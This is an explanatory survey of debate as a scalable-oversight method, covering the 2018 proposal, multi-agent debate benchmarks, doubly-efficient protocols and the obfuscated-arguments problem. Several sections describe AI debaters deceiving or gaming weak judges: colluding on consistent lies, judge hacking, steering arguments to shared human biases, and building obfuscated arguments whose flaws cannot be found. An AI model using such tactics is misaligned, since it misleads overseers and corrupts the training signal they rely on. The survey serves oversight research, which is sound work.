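# Experiments with weak judges and adversarial incentives in language model debate

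## What safety debate requires and what later systems left out

Debate is a proposed way to supervise AI systems on tasks that their supervisors cannot check unaided. Two AI systems argue over a question, and a judge, either a human or a less capable model, decides which of them earns the reward. Proponents hope that systems trained this way will learn to answer truthfully, because an opponent can win by exposing a false answer. The wider problem is called scalable oversight. Developers train language models partly on ratings of their outputs by people or other models, and those ratings become less useful when the rater cannot tell a correct output from one that only looks correct.

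The word "debate" refers to two different practices. In safety debate, two AI systems, the debaters, compete to convince a judge weaker than themselves. The purpose is to produce trustworthy training signals. In capability-oriented debate, which many researchers have used since 2023, several copies of a language model exchange answers and criticism to get more questions right, with no weaker judge and no opposed rewards.

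### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), written at OpenAI, introduced the idea of safety debate. The paper begins with how hard different tasks are for a human to supervise. A person can demonstrate some tasks, and can recognise success in others they cannot perform, such as a simulated robot's backflip. On still harder tasks, a person cannot judge even a finished answer, because its flaw is too subtle to spot. A second system could point out the flaw, but its objection may be spurious, so the first system needs a chance to reply. That reply may also be flawed, and continuing the exchange in this way produces a debate.

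In the simplest version, both agents see a question and each states an answer, and the answers may be the same. The agents then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, and each agent maximises its own chance of winning.

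Safety debate depends on a claim that Irving and colleagues regarded as empirical, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They hoped that, if this claim holds, both agents would tell the truth as convincingly as they could at every Nash equilibrium of the game, where neither agent can do better by changing only its own strategy.

"AI safety via debate" uses the example of where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali looks better until Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange stops when one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. A debater that switches to a new answer, such as Hawaii, loses. The judge therefore sees only the one line of argument that two strong opponents chose to contest, rather than every consideration about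 beaches, temperatures and seasons. This keeps the debate short even when the full argument would be far too long to read.

Both agents in this game choose what to argue for, so neither has to defend a falsehood. Many later experiments removed this freedom for convenience. But the opposition between the agents is essential. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both agents whenever both seemed honest, but decided against it because nobody has an independent definition of honesty to check against, so the agents could collude on consistent lies.

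Debate was proposed in 2018 as a training method, which readers who know it as a prompting technique often miss. One model plays both sides of the game and learns by reinforcement learning, with the judge's verdicts as rewards, much as DeepMind's AlphaZero learned Go and chess through self-play. Because human judges are too expensive to use for every training game, the proposal also allowed for a model that predicts their verdicts. After training, the developer can ask a question and take the opening answer without running a debate. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) instead proposes keeping the opponent at that stage and trusting an answer as long as the opponent points out no flaw.

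The theoretical support for debate is an analogy with complexity theory. If the judge is an algorithm that runs in polynomial time (its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length), then optimal play in a debate of polynomially many turns can settle any problem in PSPACE, the problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. The same judge can settle only problems in NP when it checks a single unopposed answer, and most theorists believe NP is much smaller than PSPACE. The extra power comes from alternating turns, since Alice must find a statement she can defend against every reply Bob could make, and must do so again at each later turn.

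The theorem assumes optimal play by debaters with unlimited computing power. No trained model plays optimally. Irving and colleagues hoped that debaters close to optimal play would also be honest, but admitted that this was far from a solid argument. They also saw that training might cycle. Agents could become honest, forget how to catch lies from lack of practice, and then lose to an agent that has gone back to lying.

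Irving and colleagues ran one small experiment. Two players saw a handwritten digit, while the judge, an image classifier trained beforehand and then frozen, saw only the pixels that the players revealed. One player defended the true label and the other a false one. The judge picked the right label 88.9% of the time with six revealed pixels, against 59.4% with six random pixels. With four pixels, the figures were 85.2% and 48.2%. In these games, the dishonest player had to commit to one false label at the start. When it could change its label during the game, the honest player's win rate fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. The players were search algorithms with full access to the judge, so the experiment provides no evidence about training. Their advantage over the judge was that they saw the whole image, not that they reasoned better. The researchers used this advantage as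 a stand-in for greater ability because machines in 2018 were still weaker than people at most tasks.

### Debate among equals

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern for capability-oriented debate. Several copies of one chat model, a version of GPT-3.5 in this paper, first answer a question independently. Each copy is then shown the others' answers and asked to update its own, and the cycle repeats. Most of the paper's experiments used three copies and two rounds. The copies usually converge on one answer. When they don't, later systems typically take a majority vote over the last round. The procedure requires only prompting and does not change the model's weights.

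On a hundred arithmetic problems, debate among copies of a model raised accuracy from 67.0% for a single copy to 81.8%, while a plain vote among independent copies reached 69.0%. On a hundred grade-school word problems, the figures were 77.0% for one copy, 85.0% for debate and 81.0% for voting. The error margins are nearly four points, so debate's lead over voting on the word problems is weak evidence that discussion adds anything. Du and colleagues found cases in which every copy began with a wrong answer but the group reached the right one, and others in which the group settled on a wrong answer and confidently affirmed it. They named the 2018 proposal as the closest earlier work and noted that, unlike their own method, it has humans assess the debate.

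Later tests have cast doubt on the value of the discussion rounds. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) compared several forms of multi-agent debate with a simple vote among five copies of a model that never saw each other's answers. Averaged over their benchmarks, voting scored 76.9% with a small Qwen model, against 73.8% for the best debate variant. With a small Llama model, the scores were 72.4% and 69.9%. They explain this with a model in which each agent shifts towards its neighbours' answers. Right and wrong answers influence an agent in proportion to how many neighbours gave them, so the expected probability of a correct answer stays the same from round to round (mathematically, it is a martingale).

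The result depends on its assumptions. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) cites it alongside a proof by Hu and colleagues that discussion can beat the initial majority under different conditions. According to *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026), training can also break the neutrality if it makes each agent's private critique of the discussion lean towards the truth. So some capability-oriented systems do train their models, but they still aim to make a group of peers answer better. The dispute over voting does not settle whether a weaker party could supervise any of these systems.

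### One question in both designs

A problem from Du and colleagues' illustrations shows the difference. The task is to find the total number of gems in a chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. The answer is 175 + 140 + 280 = 595.

In Du and colleagues' run, one copy of the model made an algebra error and answered 225, while the other correctly answered 595. After reading both solutions, the first copy changed its answer to 560, because it had subtracted the 35 a second time when counting the emeralds. It adopted 595 one round later. No third party judged which answer was right, no reward or penalty depended on whether a copy kept its answer, and the exchange did not change the model. If the correct copy had switched to the other's answer instead, the same procedure would have returned the wrong number.

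Suppose the same question goes to a safety debate. Alice answers 595 and Bob answers 560. The judge could not set up the problem but can compare one line of working with one line of the question. Alice disputes Bob's count of 245 emeralds, pointing out that twice 140 is 280 and that the question mentions the 35 only in connection with the rubies. Bob may defend his figure or attack one of hers, but if he agrees with her, he loses. The judge checks the disputed line, without having to work out 595, and names Alice the winner. She receives the reward, Bob does not, and the learning algorithm makes moves like hers more likely in the model that plays both parts. If Bob had persuaded the judge, the same update would have taught the model to argue like him.

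In practice the reward can be a fraction. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) had a judge model vote eight times on each solution. If six votes favour the debater that wrote the solution, that debater receives 0.75 and its critic receives 0.25.

Capability-oriented debate thus kept the exchange of arguments but dropped the features meant to make it trustworthy. Research since 2023 has been restoring these features, though seldom all of them together. Experimenters have again made the judge weaker than the debaters. Some have trained models on opposed rewards, which matters because a judge's blind spots may do little harm until an optimiser starts searching for them. Theorists have bounded the computation each party needs, since in the original scheme the honest side might need an exponential number of steps.

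### What experimenters compare debate with

A judge who answers correctly after a debate may have already known the answer, or might have done just as well with a single adviser. Experimenters therefore compare debate with other conditions, and how much debate appears to help depends heavily on which comparison they use.

| Condition | Who argues before the judge | Who chooses the answer to defend |
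|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | Nobody | Does not apply |
| Consultancy | One system, unopposed | The experimenter; the answer is wrong half the time |
| Open consultancy | One system, unopposed | The system itself |
| Debate with assigned sides | Two systems with opposite answers | The experimenter |
| Open debate | Two systems | One debater chooses; in the usual version the other must oppose it |
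| Proposer–critic debate | A proposer, who gives an answer, and a critic, who assesses or attacks it | The proposer |

Debate is usually compared with consultancy. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common practice of training a model on human ratings. If raters cannot tell true from false, this training rewards whatever sounds true. Consultancy makes that danger explicit by requiring the consultant to argue for the wrong answer in half of all sessions. The even split gives the judge no reason to favour either answer beforehand.

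The same feature makes consultancy easy to beat. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, called it a weak baseline for this reason, and added open consultancy and open debate, in which the arguing model defends the answer it would have chosen itself. For both, they selected existing sessions in which the assigned answer matched the model's own choice, rather than running new ones. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, went further and let the critic agree with the proposer. Their consultancy has no critic, but the consultant does not have to argue for an answer it would reject.

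Direct answering is a harder test, because a protocol that cannot beat the judge working alone has not improved the judge's verdicts. In tasks built around a text, Kenton and colleagues tried direct answering without the text, which shows how well the judge can guess, and with it, which shows how well the judge could do with everything the debaters have. Instead of using a separate condition, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked the same judges for an answer before the debate, so that they could see who changed their mind and in which direction.

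### Two ways for a judge to be weaker

In an information gap, the judge is weaker only because it cannot see a text that the debaters can see. Michael and colleagues, for example, let the debaters read a short story but showed the judge only their arguments and the brief excerpts they chose to quote. This design comes directly from the 2018 digit experiment. Researchers can create the gap easily and control its size.

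Under a capability gap, the judge sees everything the debaters see but reasons less well. Kenton and colleagues argued in 2024 that this is closer to the case that matters, since a superhuman system would probably outdo its supervisors in mathematics, logic and much else, not only in access to documents. Debate can also succeed under an information gap for a simpler reason than the theory suggests. As Elasky and colleagues observed, the debaters may simply have shown the judge the decisive passage, without making the judge any better at checking an argument.

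Capability gaps are harder to measure, and they vary widely. Elasky and colleagues had debater and judge models each solve the tasks alone. On a set of abstract visual puzzles, the debater in their widest pairing solved 62.5% and the judge solved 12.5%; on programming problems, one pairing scored 73.7% and 65.2%. Carro and colleagues instead used general benchmark rankings, which reflect broader ability but do not measure the gap between the two models on the questions under debate.

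### Judge accuracy and proposer accuracy

Judge accuracy is how often the judge's verdict matches the known correct answer. Proposer accuracy is how often the proposer's answer is correct, whatever the judge decides. When the experimenter assigns the sides, only judge accuracy is informative, because the experiment's design sets the share of proposed answers that are wrong.

Judge accuracy can change without any change in proposer accuracy. In a made-up example, a proposer answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and the judge accepts every answer, so judge accuracy is 60%. If a critic then helps the judge reject 20 of the 40 wrong answers and none of the right ones, judge accuracy rises to 80%. Proposer accuracy is still 60%, since nobody has trained the proposer. Training on the better verdicts might raise it, but the debaters would then be adapting to this judge, and the verdicts might become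 less accurate. Kenton and colleagues acknowledged this limit in 2024. The theoretical guarantee of accurate supervision applies only after debaters have converged in training, while their own experiments, like most from that period, only prompted models that were already trained.

Judge accuracy can also fall while the proposer improves. Suppose training lifts the proposer to 80 right answers out of 100, while the critic learns a tone that leads the judge to reject all 20 wrong answers and 70 of the 80 right ones. Judge accuracy is now 30%, but the proposer can keep improving because the judge still accepts some right answers and no wrong ones. The critic is judge hacking, which means winning more often by exploiting the judge's errors rather than by being right.

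Judge accuracy can rise without any improvement in judgement. If the proposer's share of right answers rises from 60% to 80% and the judge accepts every answer, judge accuracy rises by the same amount. Some researchers therefore report measures that give no credit for accepting everything. In their 2026 training runs, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how closely verdicts track the truth and is conventionally zero for a judge who accepts everything. Elasky and colleagues scored the judge separately on right and wrong answers and averaged the two scores (macro-F1). They also considered accepting a wrong answer worse than rejecting a right one, because the first error rewards the model for bad reasoning while the second only withholds a reward.

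## The doubly-efficient debate protocol and what it proves

The honest debater in the 2018 theorem may need exponentially many steps, which no trained model can carry out. A debater that lacks the computing power to find the truth cannot expose its opponent's lie either, so honesty loses its advantage. In their 2023 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues changed the rules so that the honest debater always has a good strategy it can carry out, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. They called the model doubly efficient because the honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps and the judge needs far fewer.

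### Human judgement as an oracle

Complexity theorists already knew how a weak checker can verify the work of a single powerful machine if the task has an exact mathematical definition. Supervising a language model is harder because correctness often depends on human judgment. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a model that drafts a contract, where a misplaced comma can cost millions and there is no formula for whether a clause is acceptable.

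The protocol represents human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers a yes-or-no question in one step. A task is represented as a list of instructions, called a machine, that can consult the oracle at any point. The correct answer is defined as the machine's output when every instruction is carried out and a person answers every question. The classical theorems about single provers fail when a computation can consult an arbitrary oracle, so the protocol needs two competing provers.

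During training, only the judge consults real people. A debater "consults the oracle" by predicting what a person would say, using knowledge from pretraining or from earlier games. Each debate therefore requires one human rating for every question the judge asks the oracle.

A protocol counts as correct if the honest debater, who defends true claims and attacks false ones, wins with a probability above one half whatever the opponent does. The honest debater must do this within a fixed limit on computation, while the dishonest debater has no limit.

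### The deterministic protocol

Assume first that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question. Alice claims that a computation of T steps ends in "yes", and Bob disputes this.

In the first version of the protocol, the debaters repeatedly halve the disputed part of the computation. Alice states the configuration at the midpoint, which includes everything a person would need to resume from there, and Bob says which half contains an error. They repeat this on that half until a single step remains, after about log₂ T rounds. The judge checks that step, which takes at most one question to a person. If Alice's claim is false, at least one half of every disputed stretch must also be false, so Bob can always find a half to attack if he can run the computation. If her claim is true, she can run the computation once and give correct midpoints whichever halves he picks.

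The second version adds cross-examination, which lets the parties question copies of a debater that cannot communicate with each other. Developers can easily arrange this with language models by querying the same model with the earlier messages removed. Alice writes out the full record of the computation, and Bob names one line. The judge reads only that line and the earlier lines it depends on.

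### A task of 1,000 judgements

For example, suppose a regulator holds 1,000 accident reports and will order a recall if at least 400 of them describe a brake fault, which only a person can judge. The instructions are to take the reports in order, ask a person about each one, and add one to a running total for every yes. Only 399 reports describe a brake fault, so there should be no recall, but Alice claims the total is 400.

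Alice has to write a record of 1,000 lines, each with her answer for one report and the total so far. A record that reaches 400 must have a false line. Suppose it is line 637, where she counted a report about a failed headlight as a brake fault. Bob goes through the reports, predicts the human answer to each, and challenges line 637. The judge reads that report and the totals on lines 636 and 637, and asks a person whether a failed headlight is a brake fault. The person says no, so the total should not have risen, and Alice loses. The judge has used one human judgement instead of 1,000 and still does not know the true total.

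In the halving version, Alice first gives the total after report 500. That total is correct, so Bob disputes the second half. Her total after report 750 is one too high, so he disputes reports 501 to 750. After ten exchanges only report 637 remains, and the judge asks the same question about it.

Alice gains nothing by moving the error. If she answered line 637 correctly and let the total jump by two at line 800, Bob would challenge line 800, and the judge could see the bad arithmetic without asking whether the report describes a brake fault. The protocol saves the judge effort, but Bob may still have to work through all 1,000 reports to find the false line.

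### The stochastic protocol

People disagree, so a more realistic oracle answers yes with some probability. A single contrary answer no longer proves that Alice was wrong, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues have her state, at each step, the probability that a person would say yes.

The debaters then generate a random number together to decide which answer to add to the record. Each supplies a number between 0 and 1, and they keep the fractional part of the sum, which neither can influence as long as the other chooses at random. If the result is no larger than Alice's stated probability, the answer is yes. Bob can stop the process at any step where he thinks her probability is wrong. The judge then asks many raters that one question. If the share who say yes is close enough to Alice's probability, she wins. Otherwise, Bob wins. If Bob never intervenes, the last line of the record is the verdict.

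The paper's example is a review of research on caffeine and learning among college students that must exclude studies with clear methodological flaws. Alice excludes one study and estimates a 75% probability that a person would call it flawed. Bob objects, and the judge polls raters about that study alone.

Small errors can still add up. Alice might shade every probability by an amount too small for anyone to notice and shift the final result a good deal. The theorem rules this out by assumption. If no oracle probability changes by more than δ, the probability of a final yes must change by less than K times δ, for some number K. (Mathematicians call such a computation K-Lipschitz.)

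The table gives the bounds. T is the number of steps in the computation, S is the memory it uses, and l is the length of a question to the oracle. O(x) means "at most a fixed multiple of x" once the task is large enough.

| Protocol | Honest debater's time | Dishonest debater's time | Judge's time | Human judgements | How often the honest side wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic, by halving | O(T log T) | Unlimited | O(S log T) | O(1) | Always |
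| Deterministic, with cross-examination | O(T log T) | Unlimited | O(l log T) | O(1) | Always |
| Stochastic, with cross-examination | O(K²T log T) | Unlimited | O(K² + l log T) | O(K²) | At least 3 times in 5 |

Repeating the stochastic debate and taking the majority verdict raises the last figure. Similar bounds hold when Alice must find the solution herself. She then proposes a plan and justifies each step, and the instructions are now to check the justification and carry out the plan.

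In the stochastic case, the number of human judgements depends on K and not on the task's length, T, but the protocol no longer reduces that number once K reaches about the square root of T. This excludes some ordinary tasks. Suppose raters split evenly on each of 1,000 accident reports and the threshold for a recall is 500. Raising each probability by a small δ then raises the chance of a recall by roughly 25δ, and this factor grows with the square root of the number of reports. A close count is therefore at the limit of what the theorem covers. If the expected count is 300 and the threshold is 400, K stays below about 10, however many reports there are in the same proportions.

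The number of human judgements can be constant and still be very large. When K is 1, the judge in the published protocol must draw about 20 million ratings on the disputed question to check Alice's figure to within one part in 600. The researchers used Lean, a program for checking proofs, to verify a version with different constants. The theorem covers how the amount of work grows, so a developer could not use it to plan how many ratings to collect.

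### Whether the steps exist and training finds the strategy

The theorems cover only computations whose full record the debaters can write out and a person could check, given enough time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open the case of a very capable system that reaches its answer by a computation with no human-readable record of manageable length. Giving both debaters unlimited computing power would not solve this problem, because the dishonest debater could make obfuscated arguments, whose flaws the honest debater cannot feasibly locate. The theorems also assume that debaters can predict human answers very accurately on any question, and the researchers conceded that this may overestimate real systems.

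The proofs show that the honest side has a strategy with a higher expected reward, but not that self-play will find it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) rests its argument for a system's safety on four claims. The first is that the agent has become good at the debate game, which the paper treats as needing its own evidence. In the recall example, if training made Alice better at placing errors than Bob is at finding them, Bob would leave line 637 unchallenged and the judge would accept a false total. The danger is greater after training, because the developer then consults no raters and trusts any answer that Bob doesn't challenge.

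### When people are wrong in the same way

The guarantee depends on the human judgments that serve as the protocol's oracle. A perfectly played debate leads to the conclusion people would reach if they answered every question, so it reproduces any mistake they would make. The stochastic protocol tolerates random disagreement among raters, but not an error that most of them share. In an online comment, Geoffrey Irving, the first author of the 2018 proposal, separated two questions: whether the full human computation, with nothing skipped, would be safe, and whether training for debate yields something close to that computation. Systematic human bias can make the full computation unsafe, however closely training approximates it.

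Such errors do more damage when an adversary can exploit them, because the reward goes to whichever debater better predicts the judge. Suppose people would misjudge 10 of the 1,000 accident reports. A judge who checked a random line would be wrong 1% of the time, but Bob chooses which line to challenge. If Alice writes the true answers, he can challenge one of those ten lines and win. Her best defence is to predict the human mistakes and write them into the record, which leaves Bob with no reason to object.

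In a 2026 seminar talk, *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, sketched a general analysis in which debaters steer their arguments towards the judge's blind spots. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Voudouris and co-workers for the conclusion that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) had already discussed judges who are imperfect in predictable ways and debaters who might bribe or coerce them.

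*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) now provides some experimental support. In the study, 369 people judged debates about short detective stories with known solutions. One model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect, in six speeches. The researchers then rewrote the later speeches of either the truthful side or the other side to exploit a bias, by anchoring the reader on early information, adding fallacies or jargon, or making the speeches longer. Verdicts shifted towards the manipulated side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), and only 30% of participants could tell which side had been manipulated. Speaking order seems to have mattered more, since judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second.

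The average effect is fairly well supported, but none of the four techniques reached statistical significance individually. Liu and colleagues kept only manipulations that had swayed at least one of six model judges, and they told the debaters which technique to use, so the study does not show that debaters would learn such tactics through training. Their participants weighed a whole case at once, whereas a judge in doubly-efficient debate answers one narrow question. This leaves less room for rhetoric, but the question can still be of a kind the judge tends to get wrong.

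### Juries

Voudouris proposed a partial remedy called debate-by-jury, in which several human judges oversee each debate. He added that it helps when the jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated but can amplify a bias they share.

A majority vote can reduce errors or increase them. If three jurors each err 20% of the time, independently, their majority errs 10.4% of the time. But on questions that mislead 60% of people, a single juror errs 60% of the time and a majority of seven errs 71% of the time. A debater who can find such questions is therefore more likely to mislead the jury than a single juror.

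Carro and colleagues tested the proposal by regrouping the answers of their human judges. After the debate, majority votes were right 62.5% of the time, up from 43.1% before it, and votes weighted by confidence were right 65.3%, up from 45.8%. Single judges reached 57.6%. Discussion among the jurors did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before they talked and 62.2% afterwards. The samples are small and the groups started from different levels of accuracy, but the results give some support to independent voting among people.

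Juries of language models did worse. In the same study, voting brought no significant gain, and neither did increasing the number of judges from three to seven. When all the judges were copies of one model, those in the minority abandoned a right answer more often than they corrected a wrong one (25.8% against 17.7% in panels of three). Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven drawn from several models, but the researchers had also given these judges different personas, so the mix of models may not explain the whole gain.

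Two studies of models as graders, outside debate, suggest that model judges tend to make the same mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that jurors' errors had correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 in juries built from a single Qwen3 model. At a correlation of 0.95, seven jurors reduce random error about as much as 1.04 independent ones would. Juries that mixed model families also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best of ten three-judge panels scored 89.61%, only 0.06 points above the best single judge, because the strongest judges made mostly the same mistakes. Adding more model judges is therefore a weak defence against judge hacking unless they fail on different questions.

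Another approach is to change the debate itself. Irving's 2025 post, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, presents this as a partial mitigation and assumes that people do not make too many errors in unknown places.

### How little of a debate the judge must read

Later theoretical work has mostly kept the reliable oracle and studied how far the judge's effort can be reduced. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) defined debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge must inspect, across the question and transcript, to reach the right verdict every time. They proved that log₂(s) + 3 bits are enough for any function that a circuit of s logic gates can compute.

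The proof also uses cross-examination. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob points to one whose output does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's pointer, which takes log₂(s) bits for a circuit of s gates, then the value Alice gave for that gate and the values of its two inputs. In the recall example, the input is the 1,000 yes-or-no answers. A circuit that adds them up and compares the total with 400 needs fewer than 2¹⁴ (16,384) gates, so the judge reads at most 14 + 3 = 17 bits. For a circuit of about a million gates, the judge would read 23 bits, since each doubling in size adds one.

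The judge cannot do much better. A procedure that reads q bits, choosing each based on the previous ones, can depend on at most 2^q different bits. The recall decision depends on all 1,000 answers, so the judge must read at least ten bits. The same paper proves that the problems a judge can settle by reading a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input length are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, a slight extension of the class in the 2018 theorem. In the proof, Alice simulates the judge's work and Bob points to an error in the simulation, so the real judge checks only one place.

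These results concern reading time and assume all-powerful debaters. They also assume that every bit takes the judge the same effort. Fourteen of the 17 bits in the example only specify where to look, while one of the others might represent an answer that takes an expert an hour. To estimate the resources a debate would require, a developer would still need to know how hard the disputed question is and how often people get it right.

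### What the second debater adds

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, asked whether a single prover could replace the two debaters. They argued that debate depends on two equally able models with the right incentives, one of which tells the truth, and that this may not be realistic. They constructed single-prover protocols for two kinds of task. In the first, the computation is robust, meaning that its result stays the same even if a small fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. One protocol for this case needs a number of human judgements proportional to 1/ε. In the second, the oracle is a low-degree polynomial, and a single query is enough. Both of these protocols are secure only against cheating provers limited to polynomial time.

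Robustness lets the judge replace Bob with spot checks. Suppose only 300 of the 1,000 reports describe a brake fault. To claim 400, Alice must get at least 100 lines wrong, and a judge who checks 30 random lines will miss all of them only about 4% of the time. But if the true count is 399, Alice can claim 400 with one false line, and a judge who checks 30 random lines will find it 3% of the time. Spot checks also require Alice to commit to her answers before she knows which lines the judge will check, and to prove that she added them up correctly.

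Bob finds that one line. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-prover protocol can handle every computation that consults an oracle, because when a result depends on every answer, the verifier has to check every answer. With a second debater, a model does that search instead of the judge. The second debater does not have to match its opponent's computing power, since the theorems limit the honest side's computation but not the dishonest side's. It must still be able to run the computation, and it must try to win.

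This matters more if important results often depend on a single answer. Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural requirement when the oracle is human, because people make mistakes and a conclusion that one mistake can overturn means little. They suggest making results robust by rephrasing questions or taking the majority answer of several people. This works against independent errors but not shared ones, just as a jury's majority can be wrong when jurors make the same mistake.

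### Excluding fragile arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) kept both debaters but also ruled out fragile arguments. In its protocol, Alice defends a claim by splitting it into subclaims, then splitting those in turn, so that nobody has to write out the whole computation. At each level she says which subclaims are true. Bob can either show that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses at once, or pick a subclaim and continue the debate there. After d levels, a person judges the one remaining subclaim.

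The researchers give the example of a claim that holds if most published papers on a question support it. Alice says that two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, she must have wrongly counted at least a sixth of all the papers as supporting it, so Bob has at least a one in four chance of catching her by checking one of her supporting papers at random. If she says instead that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single error could overturn the result, and Bob would have to check all 50. The rules let him object to such an argument as too sensitive.

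The fractional block sensitivity, ρ, measures this sensitivity and is 4 in the two-thirds example. Bob can always choose among the subclaims with at least a 1 in ρ chance of picking a false one, and over d levels his chance is at least 1 in ρ^d. Repeating the debate somewhat more than ρ^d times makes him very likely to catch a lie. With 99 subclaims at each level and three levels, a full search would cover 970,299 subclaims, while ρ^d is 64.

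Alice's claim of exactly 400 in the recall case would fail under these rules, even if 400 were the true count. Doubly-efficient debate can settle it, because 1,000 reports are few enough for Bob to go through. The newer protocol gives up the ability to settle claims like that one in order to handle others whose full tree of subclaims is too large for either debater to search.

The earlier prover–estimator protocol, in which one side splits a claim into subclaims and the other assigns each a probability, covers the same class of problems with weaker guarantees. It limits errors only on average over many questions, and Bob's winning strategy may depend on how Alice cheats. Li and colleagues' protocol gives a guarantee for each question, and honest play is the best strategy for both sides whatever the other does. They expect this to make training more stable, but their proof covers only the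 game.

They also proved that the number of queries cannot fall much further. If the best way of splitting a particular claim has sensitivity ρ at each of d levels, any protocol that treats human judgement as a black box needs on the order of ρ^d queries to find a flawed subclaim of that claim. Their protocol is therefore optimal for each individual problem, apart from a logarithmic factor, and a better one would have to assume something about how people judge. Chen and colleagues' low-degree oracle is one such assumption, though nobody has shown that human judgement has that form.

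## Obfuscated arguments and prover–estimator debate

Splitting a claim into subclaims saves the debaters from writing out a whole computation, but it also lets a dishonest debater split a false claim into many plausible parts. One of the parts must be false, but neither debater can work out which. Barnes and Christiano encountered this in debates between people and called it the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update* (2020).

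### Debates between people about physics

The debaters argued about physics problems. The judges had passed a short test of attention and critical reasoning but had missed at least one easy physics question, so they could not solve the problems themselves. In each round, the debaters stated claims and raised objections, and the debate then moved to one disputed claim. This continued until the debate reached something a judge could decide.

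At first, dishonest debaters used simpler tactics: they gave evasive answers, or used an ambiguous word and later chose whichever meaning suited them. The researchers changed the rules to block each tactic. To counter ambiguity, for example, they had a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate explain what a statement meant. They found no rule that stopped obfuscated arguments.

An obfuscated argument has a conclusion that both debaters know is false. A few flawed steps make it invalid, but neither debater knows which ones, and the argument has too many steps to search. The honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

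Barnes and Christiano gave a general recipe for obfuscated arguments, which is easiest to follow in formal logic. Alice wants to defend a false claim F. She picks a statement A that has about a 50% chance of being true, and asserts that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these assertions is false. If A is true, it cannot imply F, because F is false. If A is false, only the first assertion is false. A debater who does not know whether A is true cannot tell which assertion to attack. Alice can then split each assertion in the same way, using new statements B and C, to produce four claims, one of which is false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and still only one is false.

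Expertise may not help to find the flaw in an obfuscated argument. People who are good at physics often reach an answer through intuition about which approach works, and that intuition is little help in assessing an argument that takes a different approach. Relying on intuition also causes difficulty for honest debaters, because they have to turn it into steps that a layperson can check. One honest argument had about 30 claims with less than half of it written out. The largest disagreement over any final claim was between probabilities of nearly 100% and 96%, and judges often had to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater. A rule that dismissed long, fragile arguments would therefore have dismissed honest ones too.

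The evidence for this is a few worked examples from one team. When a reader asked whether other experts could find the flaws, Barnes replied that nobody had tested this systematically. The debates show that people can build obfuscated arguments about ordinary physics problems, but not how often such arguments would defeat a well-prepared opponent.

### Why splitting a claim fails

In plain recursive debate, Alice splits her claim into q subclaims and Bob picks one to contest. Alice then splits that subclaim, and after d levels the judge checks the one that remains. If one subclaim is false at each level and Bob can only guess, he picks the false one with probability 1/q each time and reaches the flaw with probability 1/q^d. With ten subclaims per level and three levels, Alice wins 999 times in 1,000 while defending a false claim, and training reinforces this strategy.

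The judge cannot solve this problem by believing Bob whenever he insists that there is a flaw somewhere, because Bob could say the same about a sound argument.

Factoring provides a clean example. Alice claims that a large number has no factors, and splits this into the claims that none lies below some value X and that none lies above it. Bob can prove her wrong with a fast test that shows the number has factors without finding them. But if he could reliably say which half is false, and repeat this for each smaller range, he would have factored the number, which is infeasible for numbers of the size used in cryptography. Barnes and Christiano did not expect this case to defeat a debate, since a judge could learn that testing for primes is easy and factoring is hard. They saw no comparable warning sign in the physics arguments.

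In doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoided the problem by having Alice write out a full record in which Bob can evaluate every line, but that record can be too long. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains that a model may have learned shortcuts from its training data that let it reach an answer in far fewer steps than a person would need. Suppose the model needs 1,000 steps, and each expands into 1,000 steps that a person could check. The full record would have a million lines. A two-level debate would need only 2,000, because Alice would write out her own 1,000 steps and then expand only the one that Bob disputes. But Bob has to know which step to dispute, and Alice can fill her list with steps that neither of them can evaluate. Bob then needs her to expand all 1,000, which again takes a million lines.

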